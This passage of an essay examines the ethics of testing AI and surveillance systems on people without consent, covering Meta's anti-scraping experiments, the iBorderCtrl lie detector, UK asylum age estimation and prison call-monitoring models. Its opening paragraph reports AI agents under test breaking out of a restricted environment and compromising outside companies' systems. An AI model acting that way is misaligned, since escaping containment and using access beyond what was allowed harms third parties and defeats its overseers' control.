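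Tests can also harm people who are not subjects. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that current American regulations set no specific limit on the risks that research may impose on non-participants, and do not require their consent. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and compromised the systems of outside companies that had never agreed to take part.

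Public health surveillance is a better model for some kinds of monitoring. Health authorities count cases of certain diseases without asking each patient, because gaps in the count could hide an outbreak. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* explains that the CIOMS guideline on waivers similarly covers studies of data already in health registries, such as cancer registries. These precedents support collecting reports of harm from AI systems that people already use. Goedicke and colleagues give the example of the FDA, which makes device manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, injuries and serious malfunctions, and publishes the reports. But the case for surveillance does not justify live tests, because they expose people to new harms instead of counting harms that happen anyway.

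Hospitals also compare treatments to improve their own care. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* considers two treatments that experienced doctors use routinely but nobody has compared. A patient would get one of them anyway, so the comparison may add very little risk. Some American bioethicists want to make such studies a normal part of care, in what they call a learning healthcare system. Under their proposal, as Applied Clinical Trials describes it, research could proceed without consent if it had no negative effect on anything that matters to patients. Hospitals would have to notify the public, and many patients would sit on the ethics committees. Waiving consent is uncommon but growing. Pragmatic trials test treatments under the conditions of ordinary care, and Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical value of consulting community members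 in non-emergency trials*, report that 8.8% of those published between 2014 and 2019 waived consent.

This comparison suits an A/B test of two chatbot versions that have both been in use for years without trouble, but it fits safety tests poorly. A hospital that suspected a new drug of causing strokes could not give it to half its patients without asking them and call this quality improvement.

### Meta's tests on suspected bots

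Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) give the fullest real statement of the safety argument in *Predictive Response Optimization*. They work at Meta, and their system, PRO, decides how to respond to Instagram and Facebook accounts that seem to be scraping, which means using software to copy other users' information in bulk. The danger here comes mainly from the scrapers, and the AI system is meant to defend against them.

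PRO uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its earlier actions. It can disable an account temporarily, log it out everywhere or do nothing, and on Instagram it can also show a warning, set a puzzle or text a code to the owner's phone. For each action it predicts how much abuse will follow and how much legitimate use Meta will lose. Wilson and colleagues explain the choice with a simplified example about spam, in which PRO picks the action with the lowest value of

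predicted spam posts + *w* × predicted genuine posts blocked.

If *w* is 5, blocking one genuine post is as bad as letting five spam posts through. A separate controller adjusts the weights to keep the total burden on genuine users within a set limit. PRO also sometimes tries an action because its result is uncertain. Some users therefore get a particular treatment partly so that the system can learn how they react.

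In autumn 2023, Meta compared PRO with its existing hand-written rules. On Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, PRO reduced scraping requests by 59%, with each request weighted by how much identifiable user information it obtained. On Facebook, with about 495,000 accounts in each group, it reduced them by 4.5% on the same measure. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap to Facebook's better rules and to the greater effort they had put into PRO on Instagram. Neither test found statistically significant harm to users. Bug reports on Instagram were 12% higher with PRO, but this could be chance.

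These tests are among the easier to defend. Instagram's old rule disabled any account that scored high enough on an automation detector, so an innocent user might well have preferred PRO. Secrecy also has an obvious purpose when opponents adapt. Scraping fell by 15% when Meta added the warning screen, but about a month later some scrapers had learned to get round it.

The largest experiment, with about 1.28 million accounts in each group, instead tested whether PRO could reduce spending on text messages. PRO cut that spending by 80%, with no significant change in scraping. Saving money is a sensible business goal, but it doesn't justify a safety exception.

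The experiments also included innocent people. Meta enrolled accounts that its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious behaviour, identified as abusive with just over 90% precision. Up to a tenth of those enrolled, or about 255,000 accounts in the text-message experiment alone, may therefore have done nothing wrong. The share could be higher, because in the main tests an account qualified if any one of several classifiers flagged it. For example, if two classifiers flag the same 900 bots but each also flags a different 100 innocent users, each has 90% precision, but 18% of the combined pool is innocent.

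Some users were noticeably harmed. One of PRO's options on Instagram asked account owners to prove their identity by uploading photos of their face, and a bug left some accounts stuck in this check with no way to complete it. PRO stopped choosing the check two days after the bug was observed, without engineers telling it to, and Wilson and colleagues present this as a success. The system did correct itself, but they do not say how many people lost access or for how long.

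They also acknowledge that PRO can be too harsh on "power users", legitimate users whose heavy activity looks automated. There are so few of these users that their treatment barely affects the overall cost metrics, which can therefore hide repeated mistakes about the same people.

Wilson and colleagues give several reasons for not seeking consent. They could not predict whom the classifiers would flag, so they would have had to ask either every user or each suspect at the moment PRO acted. Building a way to ask would have taken a lot of engineering. Users who knew they were in a security study might have behaved differently, and those who agreed might not have resembled the rest. The researchers relied instead on "proxy consent", in which an institution agrees for its members, as a university might for a study of its campus network. Here Instagram and Facebook agreed to the research, and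 the reviewers who approved it noted that users had accepted terms of service that mention investigating suspicious activity.

The claim about bias is plausible for scrapers, who would presumably refuse or behave well until the study ended, but less obvious for innocent users. Wilson and colleagues admit that their claims about how consent would bias such studies "have never been tested rigorously", and they call for a study to test them. Until someone runs one, the premise that asking for consent would spoil the test rests on their judgement. Proxy consent is also weak support, because the company that agreed on the users' behalf wanted the results.

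Their argument about fair selection has a gap too. They say that a random number generator chose participants regardless of their characteristics. But it chose only among accounts that the classifiers had flagged, so if the classifiers wrongly flag one kind of user more often, those users bear more of the risk.

### What a defensible exception would require

A defensible exception would need evidence of a specific danger that the tester cannot avoid by delaying a release. The tester would also have to show that it could not answer the question with old data, shadow tests or volunteers. Meta could have asked a small random sample of its users for consent and measured how far those who agreed differed from the rest.

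The risk would have to be low for the most vulnerable subjects as well as on average, and the subjects should come from the group that stands to benefit. Before starting, the tester should write down which results would end the test and which would block the release. Otherwise a worrying result may not affect a launch the company has already planned. Afterwards the tester should tell the subjects, repair any harm it caused and publish what it found. Meta published its results, but someone locked out by the faulty identity check would also need an explanation and a quick way back in.

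Critics will object that developers will judge their own case. A developer decides how dangerous the system is, whether consent would spoil the test and what counts as a small burden, and it usually wants the test to go ahead. Requiring it to write down its reasons would help only a little. Gupta and colleagues compare such a requirement to an American law that makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their plans but does not make them choose the least harmful one. That law's critics complain that the agencies' forecasts are inaccurate and that nobody checks them later.

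Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on wellbeing, can share this worry. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* discusses how they can value consent for the sake of personal autonomy and public trust. They also have reason to want a firm rule, because developers who may skip consent whenever they calculate that doing so is best will also skip it when they have miscalculated.

Defenders can answer that outsiders rarely know a system well enough to estimate its risks. That justifies letting developers supply the estimates, but not letting them approve the test. An independent body could challenge the estimates, stop a test that was going badly and compare the predicted harm with what happened. A developer whose tests repeatedly hurt more people than it had predicted would lose the exception and have to ask its next subjects for consent.

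## The view that some systems should not be tested on captive people at all

Critics think that tools built to detect, sort or control a captive group should not be tested on captive people, even with consent and a careful estimate of the risk. Suppose an immigration agency wants to try out software that picks asylum seekers for fast removal, and asks people in a detention centre to take part. It explains the study in their own languages, promises not to penalize anyone who refuses, and gets a review board's approval. These critics would still consider the test wrong, because the detainees would be helping to improve a tool that the agency means to use against them.

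Consent does not remove this problem, because a detainee who volunteers can accept a risk only for himself, not for the people who will arrive next year and face a better version of the software. Ethics review does not remove it either, since boards usually do not consider a finished technology's effects on society.

### Who gains from the test

Critics object on grounds of justice that aiming a tool at a group is no reason to test it on them if they would be better off without it. The Belmont Report's principle of justice lets researchers recruit a burdened group when the study directly concerns that group's conditions, which can seem to permit testing software for judging asylum claims on asylum seekers. But the principle also covers who gets the benefits. A hepatitis drug tested on prisoners may help other prisoners with hepatitis, whereas when a prison tests software that predicts escapes,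 the prison benefits and the prisoners are searched more often.

Much of this criticism comes from work on migration and aid. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argues in *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020) that states test unproven technology at borders because people on the move have few rights they can enforce there. Kristin Sandvik, Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean Martin McDonald raised a similar worry about aid agencies in *Do No Harm* (2017). They use the term "humanitarian experimentation" for trying out new technology, such as biometrics or cargo drones, on people in a crisis, and they distinguish managing a risk from introducing one.

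An agency that scans refugees' irises before handing out food exposes people who already faced hunger to new risks, though it is not trying to control them. The scanner may reject someone, or a hostile government may get hold of the database. A family that needs the food can hardly refuse the scan.

The objection is harder to apply to tools with mixed purposes. Michigan's classification tool may send some men to stricter prisons, but it is also meant to protect prisoners from each other, and a man who has been stabbed may well want it to work. A reasonable test is whether people in the group, if they knew what the tool does, would have good reason to want it. This test is fairly easy to apply in some cases. In *Automating Authority*, Jones and Lanneau (2025) list potential uses of AI from studies for EU institutions, including "assigning individuals seeking asylum to detention centres", though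 they knew of nobody doing this. Asylum seekers would have no reason to help test such software unless it kept more people out of detention than officials do now.

### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that aimed to make border checks faster and more thorough. Its most controversial part was an automated lie detector, which O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe. Before reaching the border, a traveller from outside the EU would answer questions from an animated border guard while a camera recorded their face. Software would track 38 features, such as whether the left eye was open or half closed, and summarise them second by second. A neural network trained on recordings of honest and lying people would then score each second from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive).

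The system averaged the scores for each answer. It initially treated an average of 0.05 or more as deceptive, −0.05 or less as truthful, and anything in between as unknown. In the finished version, the guard's manner would change with the traveller's scores. Travellers who registered in advance would be "required (subject to providing informed consent)" to take the interview, so it is unclear what would happen to someone who said no.

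O'Shea and colleagues tested an early version, which used a still picture of a guard, on 32 volunteers who signed consent forms. All of them packed a suitcase. Fifteen answered the guard's questions truthfully. The other 17 had false identities and a forbidden item in their luggage, such as soap powder representing drugs, and had to lie.

The network classified about 97% of the data correctly when it had been trained on other parts of the same person's interview. That shows little about how accurate it would be with strangers, so the researchers also held back one honest volunteer and one liar at a time, trained the network on the other 30 people and tested it on the pair. Over nine such runs, accuracy averaged 76% for the honest volunteers and 74% for the liars. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%, and was 38% for the only honest woman in those runs.

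Even the system's average accuracy would give poor results at a real border, where most travellers are presumably honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying, and the system is as accurate as it was with the volunteers. It would catch about 74 liars and wrongly flag about 2,400 honest people, so only 3% of those it flagged would be lying.

The experiment is an even weaker guide to how the system would treat refugees. The volunteers lied because researchers told them to, and they did not risk being turned away at a border. The method is based on the assumption that lying shows partly through stress and mental effort, but a refugee who fears being sent back may show a lot of both while telling the truth.

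The volunteers were also mostly white Europeans and men. O'Shea and colleagues recognised the imbalance and wanted data from a larger and more varied group. They planned to adjust the system further after the first runs of a pilot. TheBlaze's *AI 'lie detector' test to scrutinize travelers' faces* (2018) reported that the Hungarian police would lead a six-month pilot at four crossing points in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. According to Patrick Breyer's *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, the project tested the technology on travellers. If engineers used those travellers' interviews to tune the lie detector for later travellers, this was the kind of test the critics object to.

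Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for its documents on iBorderCtrl, and the agency released only some of them. The Intercept (2019) describes hundreds of pages released to other requesters, many of them completely blacked out. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had not fully examined Breyer's request and had released too little. Breyer says the ruling gave the public access to general discussion of the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology. Details of iBorderCtrl itself, including its rate of false positives and the risk of discrimination, remained secret to protect commercial interests.

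Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023. DeBandt's *Breyer Case* explains that the Court of Justice accepted that there can be a public interest in documents about publicly funded research, but did not think it outweighed commercial secrecy. The judges corrected the lower court on two points. First, EU institutions and member states can ask for some of a project's results in confidence, but that does not satisfy the public's own interest in seeing them. Second, a project's legal duty to respect fundamental rights does not create a presumption that it has respected them, so the duty cannot justify withholding the documents people would need to check.

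Treating a system's error rate as a trade secret is also hard to reconcile with informed consent, because a traveller who doesn't know the rate cannot weigh the risk of a false accusation.

### Photographs taken for another purpose

Researchers can also test a system on captive people without meeting them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests commercial face-recognition software. In 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont reported in *Slate* that its test images included mugshots of people who had since died, photographs of visa applicants and pictures of exploited children. The children had certainly not agreed to this. The best defence of using their pictures is that software able to recognise a child in abuse images might help the police find that child, but this does not justify using the same pictures to improve a camera for airports.

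NIST also tests software that estimates people's ages. According to the British Home Office's guide *Facial age estimation* (2026), those tests now use about 11 million images from visas, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Immigration officers took the border images with a webcam. NIST describes the people in them as "cooperating", but someone who lets an officer take a photograph has not thereby agreed to help test commercial software.

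The burden on each person is slight, since a wrong guess about an old visa photograph doesn't affect anyone's visa. Critics object that people had to hand over these photographs to get something they needed, or because the police had arrested them. The state then used the photographs to measure and compare products that some of the same people may encounter when they next cross a border.

### Estimating asylum seekers' ages

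The Home Office wants to use age-estimation software on people who arrive without documents and say they are under 18. At present, immigration officers judge their age. Officers may treat someone as an adult without further inquiry only if two of them independently think his appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest he is significantly over 18. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that a child whom officers mistake for an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and can challenge the decision only through judicial review.

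The Home Office first tested the software on photographs it already held. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* describes a leaked internal report from April 2025 that the department had refused to release. Officials ran seven companies' algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visa and residence permit applications, with a smaller subset showing asylum seekers. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when doubts about age usually arise. The Home Office had therefore tested the software mainly on people who would probably never face it.

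Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records that when a member of the House of Lords asked about progress, the minister mentioned 2.5 million images "with a known age" but did not say where they came from. Someone who had submitted a photograph for a work visa would not have learned from this answer that the test might have included it.

Even the best-performing algorithm estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. Its average error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that for other groups. For Sub-Saharan African girls, the average error was 4.6 years, so it might classify a 14-year-old girl as an adult. People from Sub-Saharan Africa made up 36% of those whose age officials questioned in 2025, according to an article from *The Independent* on Newswav.

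The first-encounter photographs were usually worse than pictures of the same people taken months later. Officials could not tell whether the age estimates were poor because of the photography or because hardship had aged people's faces. Finding out would require good photographs of exhausted new arrivals whose real ages are known, and these people are in a poor position to refuse.

The Home Office has since given the contract to Cognitec Systems, a German company. Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's results for Cognitec's algorithm and found that it classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults. In the better photographs from immigration offices, it still misclassified more than a third. Officers could allow for this by treating people as adults only if their estimated age is well above 18. That would protect more children, but it would also let more adults pass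 as children and widen the relative gap between groups. With a threshold of 18, West African 16-year-olds are more than twice as likely as Eastern European ones to be classed as adults. With a threshold of 24, fewer 16-year-olds in either group are misclassified, but the West Africans are more than ten times as likely to be.

The software is not yet in use. In July 2025 a minister told the UK Parliament that it could be fully part of age assessment during 2026. The plan has since slipped, and in November 2026 Jha still said that the software would be tested through 2026 and used at the border in 2027. The Home Office says that officers will make every decision themselves, using the estimate as one more piece of information, and that they will treat people as children when unsure of their age. It has also commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the tests independently.

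Outsiders have little information in the meantime. Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood*, a campaign page from October 2026, accuses the home secretary of refusing to publish the official assessments of the plan's effects. EIN's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* summarises the Open Rights Group's wider complaint that the Home Office often cites national security when it limits what it tells people about its AI.

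In Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026), an open letter, 63 organisations argue that the software could never be lawful. Violence, malnutrition and a sea crossing can age a child's face, so a system trained without pictures of asylum-seeking children will misjudge their ages. But the signatories see no lawful way to have sought those children's consent, so they think a system trained on such pictures would be unlawful. They also ask whether the department has tested the system on asylum seekers and, if so, how it obtained their consent.

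The first half of this dilemma is stronger than the second. POST, the British parliament's science office, says that organisations must have a lawful basis for processing facial images, with parental consent "where required". A court might therefore accept a basis other than consent. Using the pictures would then be legal, but the children would still have had no say.

Some critics stop short of calling for a halt. EIN reports that the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium warned that the plan would create new risks to children without robust safeguards.

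### What happens if nobody tests the system

Defenders of testing reply that a system that hasn't been tested on a group will probably fail that group most, and that the authorities may use it anyway. The British case gives them considerable support. The Home Office signed its contract while tests were still under way, so a refusal to take part might not have stopped it. POST cites a government study that found that the main barrier to more accurate and fairer age estimation is a shortage of good, representative data, which the market is unlikely to supply by itself.

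Children also suffer from the present method. Jha cites a report by three charities, which found that officials had wrongly treated more than 1,300 children as adults in 18 months. According to POST, 17% of the people initially judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children. A boy whom officers are about to send to an adult hotel has reason to want a tool that would correct them, but nobody can tell whether this software would do that or reinforce their mistake without testing it on people like him.

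The critics also rely on such tests. Lighthouse Reports needed NIST's tests on photographs of West African teenagers to show that Cognitec's algorithm performed worse on them. If NIST had used only volunteers from American universities, the bias might not have been discovered until the algorithm was used at the border.

Critics answer that better data can make a system more effective while leaving it unjust. Glitch, a British charity, warns that the search for "representative" datasets can mean more surveillance of Black communities, and that people who treat bias as the whole problem may stop asking whether the system is legitimate. Jones and Lanneau think that "debiasing" does nothing about the exclusion and discrimination that shape how police and immigration agencies act. Even if a border lie detector were equally accurate for every ethnic group, refugees would still have to pass a machine's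 test of whether they were lying.

The argument that authorities may use a system anyway is also a poor justification for testing when the authority itself makes it. The Home Office can protect asylum seekers from the software by not using it. An outside body such as NIST cannot make that decision, so testing may be its best way to limit the harm, but someone still has to act on the results. The Home Office announced the plan in July 2025, although it had its report on the algorithms' errors by April.

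The critics' answer is convincing for iBorderCtrl, because travellers did not need a lie detector. It is weaker for age estimation, where somebody has to decide how to treat a new arrival who may be 16. Critics who reject the software need to show that another method would protect children better. POST quotes the head of the British Association of Social Workers, who thinks assessment by social workers is best. Officers could also give more people the benefit of the doubt until a social worker has seen them, although some adults would then live among children for a time.

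### Objecting to the test or to the system

People who say that a system should never be tested on captives may be objecting to the test, the system or both. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still object if all the participants were well-informed volunteers with nothing at stake. iBorderCtrl's suitcase experiment came close to this, but it does not answer the complaint that border guards should not judge travellers by their eye movements, which is about the system. The objection to using the pictures of exploited children is about the test, since using them would be troubling even if the software only unlocked phones.

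Age estimation attracts objections both to the use of people's photographs in testing and to the purpose of the software. A visa applicant can resent the use of her photograph without having a view about asylum policy. A refugee organisation may not mind the use of old photographs much but strongly oppose letting software influence whether a child gets a child's protection.

Consent, better disclosure or a fairer choice of subjects might satisfy someone who objects only to the test, but someone who objects to the system itself needs a ban on its use. Banning only the testing would have the same weakness as the strict rule on consent, since an agency could still use the system without anyone having measured its errors. This could happen at the EU's borders because, as Jones and Lanneau point out, the AI Act does not rule out emotion recognition in immigration, asylum and border control.

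Critics who want a system abolished may have reason to support some tests of it. An outside audit with published results could help them get the system withdrawn, while a developer's private trial mainly helps to improve it. But critics cannot fully control how the results are used. Both Lighthouse Reports and Cognitec can read NIST's figures, and Cognitec says it is already diversifying its training and testing data to reduce bias.

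## Whether people in custody or in need can agree freely

Most of the five positions give at least some weight to a subject's agreement, so they depend on an account of when a prisoner, a detained asylum seeker or a benefit claimant agrees freely. These people may agree because an official threatened them, because a reward distorted their judgement, or because every other option was worse. Philosophers broadly agree that a threat can make consent invalid, but they disagree about whether a lack of acceptable alternatives can too. In prisons and welfare offices, that lack is probably a more common problem than threats.

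### Coercion, undue inducement and constrained choice

Coercion means getting someone to agree by threatening him. Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, argue that offering to pay research subjects therefore never coerces them. Under their definition, quoted by Millum and Garnett (2019) in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, one party coerces another in a way that invalidates his consent only if it proposes to violate his rights or withhold something it owes him unless he agrees, and he has no reasonable alternative to agreeing. A robber with a gun meets both conditions. A patient who will probably die without an operation may have just as little choice, but his consent is valid because his surgeon isn't proposing to violate his rights.

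An undue inducement is an offer that distorts judgement. In the lecture *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, Wertheimer (2014) describes people who see only the gain and ignore the cost, or who give too much weight to what they will get soon. A possible case comes from Mississippi in the early 1900s. McDermott (2013), in *Coercion in Research*, recounts that a government doctor promised 11 prisoners a full pardon if they ate a diet meant to give them pellagra, a disease he suspected came from poor food. Six developed symptoms, and some of them suffered so much that they were willing to give up the pardon to stop. The pardon may have blinded the prisoners to the risk, or they may have judged the risk sensibly and the illness was worse than anyone expected.

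A large offer is not always an undue inducement. When researchers sought 200 men for the Stateville malaria experiments, 487 came forward. They had no promise of early release at first, but participants left prison an average of two years earlier than other inmates. A man who would rather have malaria than spend two more years in prison may be choosing sensibly. The consent forms were a clearer problem because they did not mention any risks, although one prisoner said the researchers had explained the risks aloud.

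In a constrained choice, someone understands the offer and nobody threatens him, but he has no acceptable alternative. Wertheimer thinks such a person can still consent, as people do when they take an unpleasant job to support their families. Many people who work in research ethics disagree. In a survey Wertheimer helped to run, 82% of respondents called it coercion if payment left subjects feeling that they had no reasonable alternative to taking part, and 65% called it coercion even if payment merely persuaded people who would otherwise have stayed out. Wertheimer objects that ethics boards with this view may limit payments or discourage useful studies for no good reason.

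Millum and Garnett try to explain what worries the boards. They accept that an offer seldom invalidates consent, but think it can harm a person by subjecting him to someone else's will. This happens when he acts only to avoid something he finds unacceptable, the other party got him to act by making the act his only way to avoid it, and that party's reasons don't also motivate him. In their example, someone offers a starving man food in return for dangerous, degrading work. He is better off accepting, but he has to serve a purpose that isn't his own.

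On this account, cutting the payment doesn't make anyone freer. Suppose a prisoner lets a company test speech software on him because he has no other way to pay for calls to his daughter. If the company halves the fee, he still has to take part and can afford fewer calls. Millum and Garnett suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or who share the study's aims, or paying enough to make up for the loss of freedom. Many people who hold the strict view would not accept money as a remedy, because a generous fee leaves a prisoner with as few choices as before.

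### What the authority already owes

Wertheimer's definition counts more proposals by prisons and welfare offices as threats than his remarks about payment suggest. Whether a proposal is a threat depends on what the other person is already owed. A university that visits a poor town usually owes its residents no money, so its offer to pay them is usually not a threat. But Millum and Garnett note that a government may have specific duties to the people it studies. If an agency tells a claimant that it will process his application only if he joins a software trial, it is threatening to withhold something he has a right to. An employer usually owes an applicant no job, so the same condition would constrain his choice without threatening him.

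It is hard to judge whether prisoners agree freely, because the prison that makes the offer also controls their alternatives. A prison could cut everyone's visits in January and offer test subjects an extra visit in February. If it owed inmates the original visits, it is making them take part in a test to get back what was theirs, even though the extra visit looks like a reward. The offer therefore has to be compared with what a prison ought to provide, and people disagree widely about that.

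In the Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?*, Keramet Reiter argues that research which offers treatment or meets basic needs may be coercive when prisons provide so little of either. Charles Lidz, a psychiatry professor who studies consent, replies that researchers are not threatening to make anyone's situation worse, and that bad prison conditions don't make all research with prisoners wrong. Lidz's reply is convincing for an outside university that cannot change the prison, but less so for a prison department testing its own software, because the department can improve the conditions that make its offer hard to refuse.

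People can also respond to a threat that nobody has made. Wertheimer gives the example of a patient who joins his doctor's study because he wrongly fears that his care depends on joining. An asylum seeker may have the same fear about the agency that will decide his claim. The agency's promise that refusal won't count against him helps only if he believes it.

### What prisoners say about pressure

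Researchers have asked prisoners whether they can agree freely to take part in studies, mostly medical and behavioural ones. *Coercion and informed consent in research involving prisoners* (Moser, Arndt et al., 2004) compared 30 mentally ill prisoners with 30 healthy people outside prison. Everyone considered a hypothetical drug trial and was tested on whether they understood it well enough to decide. All but one of the prisoners did, although as a group they scored lower than the others on two aspects of that ability. Their main reasons for taking part in research included avoiding boredom, meeting someone new and helping society. They also hoped that staff would treat them better if they seemed cooperative.

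Moser and colleagues concluded that prison may have influenced these men's decisions but had not coerced them, and that prisoners may have become overprotected. This is fair on Wertheimer's definition, since hoping for better treatment is different from being threatened. But a prisoner who hopes that agreeing will improve his treatment may also suspect that refusing will make it worse, and a list of reasons does not distinguish the hope from the suspicion.

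A larger survey, *Voluntary Consent in Correctional Settings* (Edens, Epstein and colleagues, 2011), also found relatively little perceived coercion on average, which somewhat surprised the researchers. They gave more than 600 men and women in prisons and community corrections in Texas and Florida a description of an imaginary study and asked how much various influences, such as other inmates or inducements from staff, would affect the decision to join. Despite the low average, a minority may feel a great deal of coercion, and nobody in the survey had to refuse an actual request from an officer.

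Later researchers questioned people who had actually joined studies. *Exploitation of prisoners in clinical research* (Christopher, Stein and Johnson, 2016) analysed the views of 70 prisoners enrolled in six clinical studies. A minority agreed with statements that suggested exploitation, and all but one thought prisoners should have more access to research. In a related study, Lidz and colleagues interviewed 55 prisoners who had taken part in trials. None felt that anyone had inappropriately pressured them to join, but a significant minority said that other prisoners or staff had pressed them not to, and some were criticised for "cooperating with the man".

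Lidz calls this sample biased because it included only people who had consented. Of the 800 to 900 interviews Lidz's team has done, about 15 were with people who had refused to join other studies. Anyone who suffered for refusing, or was too frightened to talk to an interviewer, would probably be missing from the results.

People may also report feeling free when their alternatives are very poor. *Perceptions of voluntary consent among jail diverted veterans with co-occurring disorders* (2017) surveyed 69 veterans who had entered a treatment programme, not a research study, that diverts people from jail. Of these veterans, 85.5% said they had "felt free to" enrol, while only about half said that enrolling had been their own idea. Their answers are good evidence that most did not feel bullied, but can't show that they had another acceptable option, because people may feel free when choosing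 treatment over jail.

Outsiders are not reliable judges either. Most American police searches rest on the consent of the person searched, and *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, by Sommers and Bohns, finds that uninvolved people underestimate the psychological pressure to comply with a search request. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, telling people that they could refuse did not significantly reduce compliance or make them feel freer to say no. The usual statement on a consent form that taking part is voluntary may therefore not make refusing any easier. An ethics board may also give a $50 payment too much weight compared with the pressure that comes from who is asking.

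Recent interviews give some idea of what would make prisoners more willing to take part in research. In *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research* (2025), one man said he would feel like a guinea pig if researchers tested the vaccine only on prisoners, and would accept it only if it were for everyone. A woman insisted that the decision was hers because it was her health. Others wanted to know who would take responsibility if something went wrong. In *Developing an ethical framework for the recruitment of people who inject drugs* (2024), three of the 21 incarcerated men interviewed saw low prison wages and the authorities' access to their information without their input as signs of an exploitative system.

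These studies are a reasonable answer to the view that prisoners can never consent, but they are much less informative about AI tests. The vaccine might protect the person who takes it, and in a clinical trial a researcher usually explains the study and accepts a refusal. When a company uses a prisoner's calls to test monitoring software, the prisoner may get neither the benefit nor the explanation.

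### Voice samples in return for phone calls

American prisons have required prisoners to give biometric data to keep their phone access. In 2018 a counsellor at Sing Sing, a New York state prison, told John Dukes to repeat some phrases into a phone or lose access. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Dukes had only a few months left to serve but gave the voice sample because he needed to contact his family. He said nobody told him what it was for. The sample went into a system that turns voices into "voice prints", digital models that software can match against other calls. The prison phone company Securus Technologies supplied the system, and New York had enrolled about 92% of its prisoners in it.

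Texas also required state prisoners to enrol before they could make calls. In Pinal County, Arizona, those who refused could phone only their lawyers. A contract in Alachua County, Florida, provided for covert enrolment, without even nominal consent. The jail in Fort Bend County, Texas, took voice prints from everyone brought in, although most were awaiting trial, according to The Appeal's *Prison Tech Company Is Questioned for Retaining 'Voice Prints'*. The prints could stay in the system after release.

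This was mainly use of a working product rather than a test, but it clearly shows how custody affects consent. If prisoners have a right to speak to their families, the demand at Sing Sing was a threat, and coercive even under Wertheimer's narrow definition. If calls are a privilege, the prison was only attaching a condition to them, and Dukes faced a constrained choice. Aaron Mackey, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Appeal that such programmes exploit the human need to communicate with people we care about. The 92% enrolment rate is therefore weak evidence that prisoners were willing.

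Officials had good reasons to check who was speaking. Prisoners trade phone minutes, and some use another person's identification number to hide who is calling. Securus said its product helped prevent violence and the harassment of witnesses and victims of domestic abuse. But these reasons don't turn a forced choice into consent. An authority that relies on them should defend the practice as compulsory and show that it is necessary.

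### Securus's AI models

In 2023 Securus began building AI models from its archive of recorded calls. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the company built one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons. In 2025 the company piloted a broader model at places it would not name. The software scans for signs that people are planning crimes and can analyse phone and video calls, texts and emails. It flags suspicious conversations to human agents, who decide whether to act.

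Securus used prisoners' words for both training and testing. The pilot was a live test, because an alert could lead staff to investigate a caller. The company could have learned something about its error rate from a shadow test on old recordings, but not how staff would respond to alerts.

Prisoners hear a notice that their calls are recorded, but they probably don't know that a company may use the recordings to develop AI. Bianca Tylek, who directs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, calls the arrangement "coercive consent" because prisoners often have no other way to talk to their families. She also objects that Securus charges prisoners for these calls but pays them nothing for the data it gets.

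The notice does not tell people enough for informed consent to an AI test. A fuller notice would fix that, but a prisoner who understood everything would still have to accept the test or stop phoning home. Whether this is coercion in Wertheimer's sense again depends on whether he is owed a call that nobody uses for product development. Prisons can make a good case for monitoring calls, but it is harder to see why a prisoner should have to help build a company's software to phone home.

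Securus's president, Kevin Elder, defended the models by saying that they help to catch crimes while people are still thinking about them. The company also says that its monitoring has disrupted human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* notes that it gave no specific examples of AI's part in this. Without them, it is difficult to judge what the pilot achieved. Even if preventing crime justifies testing without consent, it doesn't show that anybody consented.

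American regulators have made it easier to charge prisoners for such systems, so prisoners may help pay for tests in which they are the subjects. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to raise its caps on call prices, from 6 to 11 cents a minute in state prisons, and to let companies pass on the security costs of recording and monitoring.

In July 2026, a rival company, LEO Technologies, began selling software that tracks speakers across prison calls. It advertises on its website that the software works "even when they don't want to be identified". According to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* (2026), the company promises that qualified staff will review every finding, but has not said whether it keeps the voices of people outside prison. In August, the sheriff's office in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, was planning to monitor inmates' calls with AI,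 according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement hopes to build voiceprints from detainees' recorded calls and combine them with video analysis and detention records to reconstruct what detainees do, according to Kimery (2026), *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers*. When a vendor asked how long the agency would keep the voice profiles, it answered that it had not specified a period, Manríquez reports. The agency is still only gathering information from vendors. But the plan would remove even the poor choice that Dukes had, because detainees made those calls before anyone could ask them about voice profiles.

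### Avoiding the cameras in London

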